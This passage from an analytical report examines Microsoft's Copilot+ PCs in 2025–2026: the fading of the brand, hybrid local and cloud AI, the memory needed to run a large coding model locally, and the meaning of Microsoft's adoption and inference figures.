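Businesses bought far fewer PCs from HP too, but paid much more for each one. The increase reflects both higher prices and a move to premium models, and HP does not say how much each contributed. HP is only one company, and its figures cover a later period than Counterpoint's July report, so commercial demand may have weakened in the meantime.

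Premium business laptops are more likely to qualify as Copilot+ PCs because they usually have at least 16 GB of memory and a recent chip.

### How a share can rise while sales fall

IDC's totals show how easily a type of PC can gain share in such a market. Suppose that makers shipped 12 million PCs of that type worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, which is 15.3% of 78.5 million. A year later, the whole market is down to 62.7 million:

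| Shipments of this type in the third quarter of 2026 | Change in units | Share of all PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | +25% | 23.9% |
| 12 million | None | 19.1% |
| 10.8 million | −10% | 17.2% |
| 9.6 million | −20% | 15.3% |

With no growth at all, the share rises by almost four percentage points. It still rises by about two points if shipments fall by 10%, because shipments of other PCs fall faster. In general:

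new share = old share × (1 + change in the type's shipments) ÷ (1 + change in all shipments)

When the market shrinks by 20.1%, a type of PC has to increase its share by about a quarter, here from 15.3% to 19.1%, to keep its shipments level. A maker could therefore truthfully announce that this type of PC had reached a record 18% of the market in a quarter when shipments of such PCs had fallen by 700,000.

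Apple's growth similarly raised the market share of the wider category of AI-capable PCs without adding any Copilot+ PCs. Counterpoint found that Apple's shipments rose by 13% in the second quarter of 2026 while the overall market fell by 4%, and nearly all Macs count as AI-capable.

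## The fading of the Copilot+ name and the turn to hybrid intelligence

On 16 October 2025, two days after it stopped supporting Windows 10, Microsoft changed what it meant by an AI PC. Analysts use the term for a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip unit built for AI work. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) instead describes an AI PC as one whose owner can talk to it in ordinary language, show it the screen and ask for help, and have it carry out tasks. By that definition, a five-year-old laptop with no NPU is an AI PC if it runs Windows 11 and the Copilot assistant.

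### Cloud features for every Windows 11 PC

Anyone with Windows 11 who switched the feature on could now start a spoken conversation by saying "Hey, Copilot". Copilot Vision could look at a shared screen and show the user where to click. Testers would soon get an experimental agent, Copilot Actions, that could sort holiday photos or pull information out of a PDF on the PC. The Copilot assistant works over the internet, so none of this required an NPU.

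Microsoft discussed Copilot+ PCs only near the end of the post, where it recommended them to people who wanted the "fastest, most secure experience". Prices started at $679.99 for an HP OmniBook 5. The post described only one new feature for these machines, a minor one that would let testers schedule a Zoom meeting by hovering over an email address on the screen.

Some of the cloud features also did much the same thing as features Microsoft had used to sell Copilot+ PCs. Testers could ask Copilot for "my school paper from my Econ 201 class", and it would search their OneDrive files. The improved Windows search on Copilot+ PCs also accepts such descriptions. Local search can work offline and keep the question on the PC, but that was a weak reason to pay for a 40-TOPS machine for someone whose files were already in OneDrive.

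The new message made commercial sense. Millions of people were replacing Windows 10 PCs that autumn, and few of the new machines met the Copilot+ standard. If Microsoft had kept presenting AI as something for Copilot+ PCs, it would have implied that most of its customers had bought the wrong computer.

Local AI features also began to spread beyond the NPU. Windows AI APIs let apps use the models Microsoft supplies with Windows. In June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), the company released previews that let speech recognition and video sharpening run on a CPU and the Windows language model run on a capable graphics card. The change gave developers a larger audience and customers one less reason to look for an NPU.

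### Surface PCs without the label

In September 2026, Microsoft introduced a Surface Pro and a Surface Laptop with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 chips. Both met the Copilot+ requirements, but Microsoft did not use the name to sell them. "These are not called Copilot+ PCs", Brett Ostrum, the corporate vice president in charge of Surface, told Windows Central (quoted in Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand*). He added that Microsoft was still focusing on AI that runs on the device. Bowden (2026), who first reported the interview in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, writes that the new machines support all the Copilot+ features.

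Kedar Kondap, who runs Qualcomm's PC chip business, told Windows Central much the same. He said the Copilot+ PC name had defined hardware that could run features on an NPU. He thought those features would continue, but probably without the name.

Nvidia was also preparing Windows PCs built around the RTX Spark chip. Huculak writes that they meet the Copilot+ specification but that Nvidia does not market them under that name. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, writes that PC makers are also retreating from the name. TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) adds that Dell brought back its XPS brand in January, a year after dropping it. That is weaker evidence of a retreat, because XPS is Dell's own name for its premium laptops and can appear on a machine that also carries the Copilot+ label.

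Journalists kept using the Copilot+ name. Bowden (2026) wrote on 19 October, in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, that Microsoft was evolving these machines "after a period of stagnation". Another version of his headline called them "Hybrid intelligence PCs", a phrase that has not yet caught on. Microsoft has not given writers a better short term for a Windows PC with a 40-TOPS NPU and 16 GB of memory.

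Analysts who count Copilot+ PCs now have to check each model's specifications, because the advertising no longer identifies the new Surface models.

### Did the label fail, or was it no longer needed?

TechSpot calls the change a tacit admission that customers had not responded to the idea of PCs as AI devices. Dell's remarks about consumers and the Canalys survey of resellers support this. Huculak also blames the delay of Recall, which gave the name a bad start before most people knew what it meant.

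Kondap's remark suggests a kinder explanation, that the name faded because the hardware became common, just as laptop makers stopped advertising built-in Wi-Fi when every model had it. By the autumn of 2026, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm were all selling mainstream chips with NPUs fast enough for Copilot+, and Davuluri would soon say that Copilot+ PCs made up over 40% of recent commercial laptops. Microsoft has kept the 40-TOPS requirement and continues to build Windows features around it.

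But a 40% share means that more than half of those laptops lacked something on Microsoft's list, so a buyer could easily end up with a machine that does not run Click to Do. Even Microsoft's own range includes Surface laptops with 8 GB of memory alongside those with 16 GB. A label that people understood would help buyers tell these machines apart. Microsoft dropped the Copilot+ label anyway, which suggests that it was not helping to sell computers, even as the hardware spread.

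Microsoft also had too many products called Copilot. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* that the company now wants to avoid burdening customers with numerous Copilots, and that many users had complained about the assistant's constant presence in Windows. The name "Copilot+ PC" was especially confusing because it suggested that the assistant needed special hardware.

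Microsoft had already changed its wording once without changing its plans. In November 2025, Davuluri called Windows an "agentic OS", an operating system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for the user. Customers reacted quickly and angrily. GeekWire reported in September 2026 that he had since changed how he talked about the idea but had not completely reversed his position.

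### How hybrid intelligence divides the work

Microsoft presented its new approach in San Francisco on 7 October 2026. Nadella said Windows was becoming a system for "hybrid intelligence", in which AI runs partly on the PC and partly in the cloud. In an announcement that a Windows forum reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Davuluri said agents run locally "when it makes sense" and use the cloud when they need to.

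Software chooses between a local model and the cloud for each task. *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* (Quickenden, 2026) gives sorting files, changing settings and summarising a document on the PC as examples of work for a local model. These tasks are small and often private. Long chains of reasoning and large programming jobs go to the cloud because they need more computing power than a laptop has. An organisation's IT department can control the choice.

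In June, Microsoft explained the process in most detail for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant that developers use by typing commands:

1. The developer sets up a local model and gives the assistant a job with the command "/fleet".
2. The main agent, which runs in the cloud, breaks the job down into tasks.
3. It assesses how complex each task is and compares that with the size and ability of the local model.
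4. It passes the suitable tasks to helper agents that use the local model, and the rest stay in the cloud.

Suppose a developer wants to add a login page to a website. The main agent might have a large cloud model design the password system and have the local model write the help text and some simple tests. The developer pays the cloud provider for fewer tokens, and the strongest model still does the hardest part.

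This arrangement saves money more effectively than it protects confidential code. The main agent plans in the cloud, so it has to receive the request and any relevant information about the code. A company that wants to keep its code off the internet would have to use only the local model, which Microsoft showed was possible by running a coding model on a PC in airplane mode.

The main example for ordinary users came from Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, who described asking it to collect all the files for a tax return from across a laptop without using the cloud. Herrera reports that working locally should make the task cheaper and faster. In the announcement, Davuluri also tells customers that local models will help their "tokens go further", since work done on the PC doesn't use cloud tokens. Microsoft also benefits when customers pay a fixed monthly fee, because each task that runs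 on a customer's own chip saves Microsoft the cost of running it in a data centre.

In 2024, Microsoft sold Copilot+ PCs on features that other PCs did not have. Under this plan, a PC with no NPU could offer much the same assistant by sending everything to the cloud. The NPU would lower running costs, increase privacy and allow some offline use. These advantages matter, especially to businesses, but they are hard to show in a shop.

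### Why the coding model does not fit on most Copilot+ PCs

The model in the airplane-mode demonstration was a coding model of Microsoft's own. Quickenden puts it at 137 billion parameters, or weights. That is the size in Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card*, which describes the version the company launched in June. The version it released for local use on 7 October was MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) gives its size as 138 billion. The difference hardly affects the memory it needs:

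memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, 138 billion weights take up 276 GB. At 3 bits, they take up about 52 GB. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) reports an actual file size of 53 GB. The file uses mixed precision, with more bits for some weights than others, and averages about 3.1 bits per weight.

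| Memory | Size |
|---|---|
| Minimum in a Copilot+ PC | 16 GB |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 3 bits per weight (calculated) | 52 GB |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the file Microsoft supplies | 53 GB |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 16 bits per weight | 276 GB |

The compressed model is therefore more than three times as large as the 16 GB of memory in a minimum-specification Copilot+ PC. Stronger quantisation cannot make it fit, because 16 GB would leave less than one bit for each weight even if Windows and every other program used no memory.

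Speed would be much less of a problem. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many groups of weights for each token. Those groups contain 5 billion weights at 3.1 bits each, so the chip has to read about 1.9 GB from memory per token. The first Snapdragon Copilot+ PCs could read about 135 GB a second, which would allow up to 70 tokens a second if the model fitted in memory. Vijayan measured a median of 51 tokens a second on an RTX Spark PC, with a very long input of 120,000 tokens.

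The next token may need a different set of experts, though, so all 138 billion weights have to be quickly accessible. A Copilot+ PC could keep most of them on its storage drive, but a drive that reads 5 GB a second would take almost 0.4 seconds to fetch 1.9 GB for each token, so the model would produce fewer than three tokens a second. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat, but the model would still be very slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens of code.

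Besides the weights, memory has to hold the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and grows as the text gets longer. *Local AI in GitHub Copilot* (El Bruno, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to run the model on a computer with four 16 GB graphics cards. The weights took up 52 of the 64 GB. With the context, the amount of text the model can take into account, set to its maximum of about 262,000 tokens, the program ran out of graphics memory before it could start, even though the computer had hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory. It ran once the developer reduced the context.

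This explains why Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) recommends a device with more than 120 GB of memory for the best performance, which is much more than the size of the file. A PC with 64 GB might run the model with a short context and few other programs open, but a programming agent needs a long context to keep track of a large project.

A model of this size could need less memory in future. Edge0 (2026), which develops AI for personal computers, released a model with 145 billion parameters in November and reported that it runs on a compatible laptop at more than 80 tokens a second, with peak memory use of 29 GB. That peak is a little over half the size of Microsoft's file, though the model is slightly larger. It equals 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either compress the model heavily or leave part of it on the drive. Even so, 29 GB is nearly twice the memory of a minimum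 Copilot+ PC, and few people will have that much to spare during a memory shortage.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a modest-sized model by data-centre standards. Microsoft calls it "small" and compares it in the model card with other companies' cheaper models. It solved 72.6% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, against 69.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69.2% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini. Microsoft says the 3-bit version performs comparably to the original. A developer with a suitable PC therefore gets a useful everyday assistant but would still want the cloud for difficult work.

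### The RTX Spark PCs

Microsoft addressed the memory problem with a much more expensive kind of computer. The Surface Laptop Ultra, which went on sale on 16 October, combines an Nvidia processor of up to 20 cores with an Nvidia graphics unit. The two share up to 128 GB of memory, and the graphics unit can use nearly all of it for a model, whereas each card in El Bruno's computer could use only its own 16 GB. ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI also announced devices for hybrid intelligence.

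The laptop starts at $2,599, nearly four times the price of the HP OmniBook 5 that Microsoft recommended a year earlier. It can have up to 128 GB of memory, but the base model may well have too little to run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a desktop for developers that Microsoft planned to sell from November, always has 128 GB and costs $5,999.

Microsoft rates the Dev Box at up to 1 petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second (TOPS). That rating is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so it cannot be compared directly with the 40-TOPS minimum for a Copilot+ NPU. If sparsity and the lower precision each double the figure, as is usual for Nvidia's recent chips, the comparable speed is about 250 TOPS, roughly six times the Copilot+ minimum. That speed comes mainly from the graphics unit. The eightfold difference in memory matters more for running the coding model.

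Whether such a machine saves money depends on how heavily its owner uses AI. Suppose a developer spends $200 a month on cloud models and can move half of that work to a Dev Box. The company would save $100 a month and need five years to recover the $5,999, not counting electricity. If the developer spent $2,000 a month, it would take six months. Cloud prices are also falling. Microsoft offers MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud for a quarter of what it charged for the version it launched in June. Cost alone is therefore a good reason for heavy users to buy one of these PCs, but not for most office workers. Some companies will also pay to keep their code on their own machines.

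A company that buys RTX Spark PCs for local AI has a much clearer motive than one that replaces worn-out office laptops, but a total for all Copilot+ PCs can include both companies' purchases.

### Small models for ordinary NPUs

In June, Microsoft announced two small language models of its own for less powerful PCs. One of them, Aion 1.0 Instruct, handles everyday text tasks such as summarising and rewriting. Microsoft describes it as smaller and faster than the language model it replaces in Windows. Developers could try it in test versions of the Edge browser, and Microsoft planned to publish the model's weights in July so that developers could use it elsewhere.

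The more ambitious Aion 1.0 Plan has 14 billion parameters and can work out what a user wants, manage files, operate other programs and direct helper agents. Copilot would need roughly these abilities to collect someone's tax documents without the cloud. Microsoft said the model would come with Windows on "capable devices".

A Copilot+ PC with the minimum 16 GB of memory could hold Aion 1.0 Plan, but with limited room to spare. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 7 GB and leave 9 GB for its KV cache, Windows and everything else. If it uses all its weights for every token, a PC that reads 135 GB from memory per second could generate at most 19 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent that has to write a long plan before it acts.

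NPU speed matters more when such a model has to read. Aion 1.0 Plan can take in about 32,000 tokens, enough for a folder of letters and receipts. Reading that much takes about 900 trillion operations, again assuming that the model uses all its weights. This would take at least 20 seconds on a 45-TOPS NPU, 11 seconds on an 80-TOPS one, and 90 seconds on a 10-TOPS one from before the Copilot+ standard. Agents that read many files would therefore give people a better reason to want a fast NPU than most of the 2024 features did.

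Bowden reports that Microsoft is giving existing Copilot+ PCs hybrid intelligence features that will run on the device or in the cloud as needed. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can use small models to find files, change settings and summarise documents locally, but it will have to send a large programming job to the cloud, just as a PC without an NPU does.

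## The October 2026 figures: 40% of commercial laptops and two trillion inferences a month

Only people with suitable PCs can use small local models. Davuluri gave some figures on Copilot+ PC adoption at Microsoft's event in San Francisco on 7 October 2026, but they were a small part of the event. Siegal (2026), in *Windows And Surface Event October 2026*, wrote during the presentation that Copilot+ "wasn't a major talking point", after a fellow reporter said it was "super surprising" to hear Microsoft mention Copilot+ at all.

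### What Microsoft said

The fullest account comes from CRN, a trade magazine for IT resellers. Millward reports three figures there:

- Over 40% of the "laptops being built for business" are Copilot+ PCs.
- They amount to tens of millions of PCs a year.
- PCs run more than two trillion inferences a month locally, to improve search, imaging, video calls and other experiences.

He attributes the first two to Davuluri and the third to Microsoft. All three are paraphrases, so the original wording may have been more exact. Microsoft gave the figures little prominence in writing. Davuluri's post for the event, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, opens with a five-point summary that covers security, local models, Copilot, new PCs and everyday Windows features, but not adoption. It is unclear whether Microsoft updated the figures at its Ignite conference in November,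 for which it published another Windows post on the 17th.

Each figure leaves important details open:

| Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Over 40% of business laptops | The period and region, whether it refers to machines or models, whether the total includes Macs, and what makes a laptop a business laptop |
| Tens of millions a year | Whether it includes consumer laptops and desktops, and whether it refers to shipments or sales |
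| Over two trillion inferences a month | Which machines and which month it covers, and what counts as one inference |

Whether the 40% refers to machines or models could matter most. Suppose a maker offers ten business laptop models, and four of them are Copilot+ PCs. If those four are expensive, they might be 40% of its models but only 10% of the machines it sells. "Being built" could describe either, although the reference to tens of millions of PCs suggests that Davuluri meant machines.

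Including or excluding Macs makes less difference. If a tenth of the laptops businesses buy are Macs, 40% of Windows business laptops is 36% of all business laptops.

Microsoft also has to decide whether to count PCs by name or by hardware. Two weeks before the event, Morales reported that its newest Surface models meet the Copilot+ requirements but do not carry the name. Microsoft presumably counts by hardware, since dropping the label would otherwise have reduced its own total. The Nvidia-based PCs raise the same question, because Millward calls them Copilot+ PCs and Nvidia does not, but they went on sale after the event and cannot have affected the October figures.

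### Do the first two figures fit together?

A rough calculation can check whether 40% of business laptops would really be tens of millions of machines:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All PCs shipped in a year | 260 million | Assumption, between IDC's 285 million for 2025 and four times its count for the third quarter of 2026 (251 million) |
| Laptops among them | 208 million | 80%, the notebook share in Omdia's count for the same quarter |
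| Business laptops | 83 to 104 million | Assumption that businesses and public bodies buy 40% to 50% of laptops |
| Copilot+ PCs among those | 33 to 42 million | Davuluri's 40% |

The result is well within "tens of millions". The weakest assumption is the business share of laptops, but the result would fall below 20 million only if that share were below 24%.

This is a weak test, however, because "tens of millions" could mean anything from 20 million to 90 million. With 83 to 104 million business laptops a year, a 25% Copilot+ share would also fit that description. The two figures are therefore consistent, but the second adds little support to the first.

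The 40% may also apply only to recent production. If the Copilot+ share rose steadily from 10% to 40% over a year, it averaged 25%, and makers shipped 21 to 26 million of these laptops that year. Both of Davuluri's statements would still be true, but far fewer machines would be in use than if the share had been 40% all year.

### Is 40% believable?

Even without consumer models, 33 to 42 million machines would be 13% to 16% of all PCs shipped in a year. In early 2025, IDC put the Copilot+ share at 1.9%. A closer comparison comes from CONTEXT's European figures for the summer of 2025, in which 46% of notebooks sold through commercial channels were AI-capable and 15% of all AI-capable notebooks were Copilot+ PCs. If that 15% also held for AI-capable commercial notebooks, about 7% of all commercial notebooks were Copilot+ PCs. Reaching 40% would mean an almost sixfold increase in little more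 than a year.

That is a large increase, but chip makers alone could have caused it. In 2026 Intel and AMD put NPUs of 40 TOPS or more into many of the chips that business laptops use by default. A 40% share for Copilot+ PCs among business laptops is also plausible given HP's figures. Nearly 60% of the PCs HP shipped from August to October were AI PCs in the wider sense. HP doesn't make Macs, so these were all either Copilot+ PCs or machines with slower AI hardware. Business laptops also tend to have newer chips and more memory than cheap consumer models, so they are more likely to qualify as Copilot+ PCs.

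New software is a less likely cause. Bowden says Copilot+ PCs were stagnating before the October announcements. If their share of business laptops rose several times over while Microsoft was adding little to attract buyers, the new chips probably caused most of the increase.

### What counts as one inference

In the third figure, two trillion inferences a month, Microsoft is probably counting each complete run of a model on one input as an inference. It must mean something much larger than a single multiplication or addition, because one 40-TOPS NPU can do two trillion of those in a twentieth of a second.

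Stevie Bathiche, a technical fellow at Microsoft, gave an earlier version of the figure at Qualcomm's annual Snapdragon Summit in September 2025. TWIML AI's *Snapdragon Summit 2025 performance gains meet ecosystem momentum* reports it as "up to 1.4 trillion AI inference operations per month" on Copilot+ PCs. Ali, in *The PC is dead. Long live the PC*, quotes him as saying that the machines "average 1.4 trillion monthly inference steps". The accounts differ on whether this was an upper limit or an average, but the word "steps" suggests that Microsoft counts each pass through a model, and a single user task can take thousands of passes.

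Some rough examples show how much this matters. The rates below are assumptions, since programs differ in how often they run their models:

| Activity | How often a model runs | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a file by description | Once, to convert the query into a vector | 1 |
| Summarising an email in 300 tokens | About once per token | About 300 |
| Leaving Recall on for an eight-hour day | Twice for each snapshot, with one every five seconds | 11,520 |
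| Blurring the background in a 30-minute video call | Once per frame, at 30 frames a second | 54,000 |
| Sharpening the picture in an hour of gaming | Once per frame, at 60 frames a second | 216,000 |

Video produces such high inference counts because the picture keeps changing. To blur the background, a model has to separate it from the speaker in each frame. When the speaker moves, the previous result is out of date, so the model runs again, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later. Automatic framing, which Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs* gives as an example of NPU use, also requires tracking the speaker's position. If a call uses several effects and each has its own model, the count rises further. A program can reduce it by analysing only every second frame.

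The improved Windows search does most of its computing before anyone searches, because Windows has to convert files into vectors in advance and again when they change. If a new laptop had 10,000 documents and Windows divided each into ten passages, building the index would take 100,000 inferences, and each search would add one more.

Image tools fall somewhere in between. The user asks for one picture, but each step in refining it can count as an inference.

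Not everyone welcomes this activity. In *Why Microsoft's cheapest new Surfaces might accidentally be its best*, Endicott (2026) praises the 8 GB Surface models, which fall short of the Copilot+ standard, for a leaner version of Windows "completely free of background AI processes". An owner who shares that view would see many of the inferences in Microsoft's total as a reason to choose a different PC.

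### Two trillion inferences divided among the machines

The average per machine depends on how many machines the total covers. Makers had probably shipped 5 to 10 million Copilot+ PCs by September 2025. Adding the 33 to 42 million business laptops calculated above gives 38 to 52 million. Consumer models would raise this number, and a slow start to the year would lower it. Fifty million is a reasonable round figure, though perhaps high.

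Two trillion inferences a month on 50 million machines is 40,000 each. If a webcam effect uses one inference per frame at 30 frames a second, it reaches 40,000 in about 22 minutes:

| Machines covered | Inferences per machine per month | Equivalent in video effects |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 80,000 | 44 minutes |
| 50 million | 40,000 | 22 minutes |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 11 minutes |

The last row covers the case where Microsoft also counts inferences on Windows PCs with slower NPUs. Millward's paraphrase doesn't limit the inferences to Copilot+ PCs, and Gartner's figures imply that makers other than Apple shipped nearly 70 million AI PCs in 2024 and 2025 alone.

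Twenty-two minutes a month is very little for a webcam effect, since many office workers spend longer than that on video calls in a single day. If the inferences were all for video effects, even two trillion a month would leave the hardware idle nearly all the time.

### How many people use the features by choice?

Most of the two trillion inferences must be automatic, however Microsoft defines the term. Even if it counts only complete jobs, so that blurring the background for a whole video call is one inference, the average of 40,000 a month per machine would be 2,000 on each of 20 working days, or one every 14 seconds for eight hours. People don't ask a computer for help that often. If each person made 50 requests a working day, which is already a lot, it would take two billion machines to reach the total, or about seven years of PC shipments at the 2025 rate.

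The total therefore provides almost no information about deliberate use. If every employee at one company searches for files by description 30 times a day, each runs 600 inferences a month. A second company with the same laptops would run 90 times as many per employee if nobody used AI search but everyone joined one half-hour video call a month with the background blurred. The first company would still be making far more use of what is new in a Copilot+ PC.

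An average also hides differences between users. Five million people who each blurred their background for about an hour a week could produce all two trillion inferences, even if the other 45 million machines did no AI work. Microsoft's total would be the same if all 50 million owners used the effect for a few minutes a week.

People still want some of this automatic work. An employee who turns on background blur has chosen to use it, even if the model then runs thousands of times without further instructions. People also benefit from software they never notice, such as email spam filters. An NPU that keeps someone's face in the frame through a two-hour meeting without draining the battery is useful, even if that person never deliberately used an AI feature.

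Video calls are a weak reason to buy a Copilot+ PC, because a 10-TOPS NPU can handle the basic camera effects, and video-call programs could blur a background on an ordinary PC long before Copilot+ PCs existed. TWIML AI argues that the 1.4 trillion inferences of 2025 were more than a vanity metric because they represented work moved out of the cloud. That is probably true of some writing and image tools. But if video effects account for most of the inferences, it is unlikely that most of the work moved from the cloud, since people's own computers were already handling those effects.

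### Inferences grew more slowly than the number of machines

Microsoft's total for monthly inferences rose from 1.4 trillion in September 2025 to just over two trillion in October 2026, an increase of about 43%. The number of Copilot+ PCs must have grown much faster if makers were by then shipping tens of millions a year.

| | September 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences a month | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
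| Copilot+ PCs in use (estimated) | 5 to 10 million | 50 million |
| Inferences per machine (calculated) | 140,000 to 280,000 | 40,000 |

By these estimates, the average machine ran at least 70% fewer inferences than a year earlier. Even if only 25 million Copilot+ PCs were in use by October 2026, the drop would be more than 40%. If the later total also includes PCs with slower NPUs, inferences on Copilot+ PCs alone grew by less than 43%, and the drop per machine was even larger.

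One explanation is that the buyers changed. In the first year, people had to seek out a Copilot+ PC and usually paid extra, so more of them may have been interested in its features. By 2026 many employees received one from their IT department. Companies can also block Recall's snapshots, which removes a steady source of inferences. This explanation would fit well with the view that businesses were mostly replacing old laptops.

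But the comparison is too rough to prove it. Microsoft may have changed how it counts, or changed its software to get the same result while running models less often. Bathiche's "up to" may refer to an unusually busy month. "More than" two trillion could also mean well above two trillion, although a company would normally say three trillion if it had reached it. A fall of 70% is too large for only some of these errors to explain, but all of them together could.

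Microsoft could settle much of this by publishing how many people deliberately use at least one Copilot+ feature each month, excluding anything Windows runs by default and reporting business and home users separately. A typical figure per machine, such as the median, would also show whether a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the activity.

### Why a large base matters to developers

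The strongest case for the importance of Davuluri's figures does not depend on why people bought the machines. A developer who wants to add a feature for NPUs has to pay for the work once, however many customers can use it. The cost per user is:

cost per user = cost of development ÷ (suitable PCs in use × share of their owners who use the program)

Suppose the work costs $200,000 and 1% of Copilot+ PC owners use the program. With 8 million of these PCs in use, the feature reaches 80,000 people at $2.50 each, and with 50 million it reaches 500,000 people at 40 cents each. Many features that would have lost money in 2025 could therefore pay for themselves in 2026, even if customers were no more interested in AI than before.

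In 2024, people had little reason to buy a PC with an NPU because few programs used one, and developers had little reason to write those programs because few people had NPUs. Advertising did not solve this problem, but ordinary replacement can, because companies that replace worn-out laptops add NPUs to the market even if they have no use for them. If good software follows, later buyers may choose a PC for its NPU. Engadget made a related point in 2025, arguing that the Copilot+ plan had fizzled but had at least reshaped premium PCs.

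Fifty million Copilot+ PCs are still a small part of the whole market. At the pace of 2025, makers ship more than 1.1 billion PCs in four years, so if PCs stay in use for about that long, Copilot+ PCs make up around 4% of them. The base is much more attractive to companies that sell business software, because their customers buy laptops in large batches. A firm that replaced all its laptops in the summer of 2026 may have a fast NPU in every one, and if so, its software suppliers can rely on that hardware even though most other PC users lack it.

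Developers had begun to use NPUs well before October 2026. TWIML AI, whose author attended the 2025 summit at Qualcomm's expense, lists Adobe Premiere, Affinity Photo, DaVinci Resolve, WhatsApp and Zoom among the Windows programs with features that run on NPUs. The video editor Filmora rendered effects 25% faster on Qualcomm's NPU than on the CPU. Topaz Labs, which makes tools for improving photos and video, adapted more than 30 of its models for the NPU and found that they ran 30% faster than on the CPU and GPU together.

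These gains are useful to people who edit video for a living, since a job that used to take ten minutes now takes eight. But few people would replace a laptop for that, and TWIML AI concludes that local AI still lacks a "killer app", a program that people buy the hardware to use. It also points out that many programs now run in a browser and do their heavy computation in a data centre. Their developers may have little use for an NPU even if every customer owns one.

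Microsoft has also made NPUs less necessary for developers who do want local AI. At its Build conference in June 2026, Nadella told them they could now use the full range of graphics chips through Windows ML, and that software for local AI could run "across all of the install base". APH Networks' *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* took this as a dismissal of Copilot+ PCs. That goes a little too far, since an NPU still uses less power. But Nadella's argument gives developers more reason to write local AI software, and it makes the number of Copilot+ PCs a poorer measure of that software's market.

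Other evidence shows demand for local AI more clearly. Holmes, in *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit*, describes the October event as Microsoft's response to the Mac Mini, a small Apple desktop that AI customers and app developers buy because it can run models itself. Herrera also reports that local AI has become popular with programmers and other users because it can be cheaper and safer than the cloud. People who choose a computer to run AI locally show their interest much more directly than employees with standard-issue laptops do, but the Mac Minis they buy don't count as Copilot+ PCs.

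Microsoft itself may be the developer with most to gain from a large base of Copilot+ PCs. The company says in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) that Copilot on these machines will start to use local models "in the coming months". It will be able to organise files, look for faults in the PC and carry out longer tasks, with the user's permission. Microsoft doesn't have to persuade an outside company to write this software, and it saves on data-centre costs when customers use it.

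Copilot's local models will also add to the inference count. If Copilot writes 2,000 tokens while it sorts someone's tax documents, that one request could add about 2,000 inferences. Microsoft's next total could rise sharply even if the number of people using local AI grows only modestly. A much better measure of demand would be the number of people who give Copilot such a task each month and come back to do it again.
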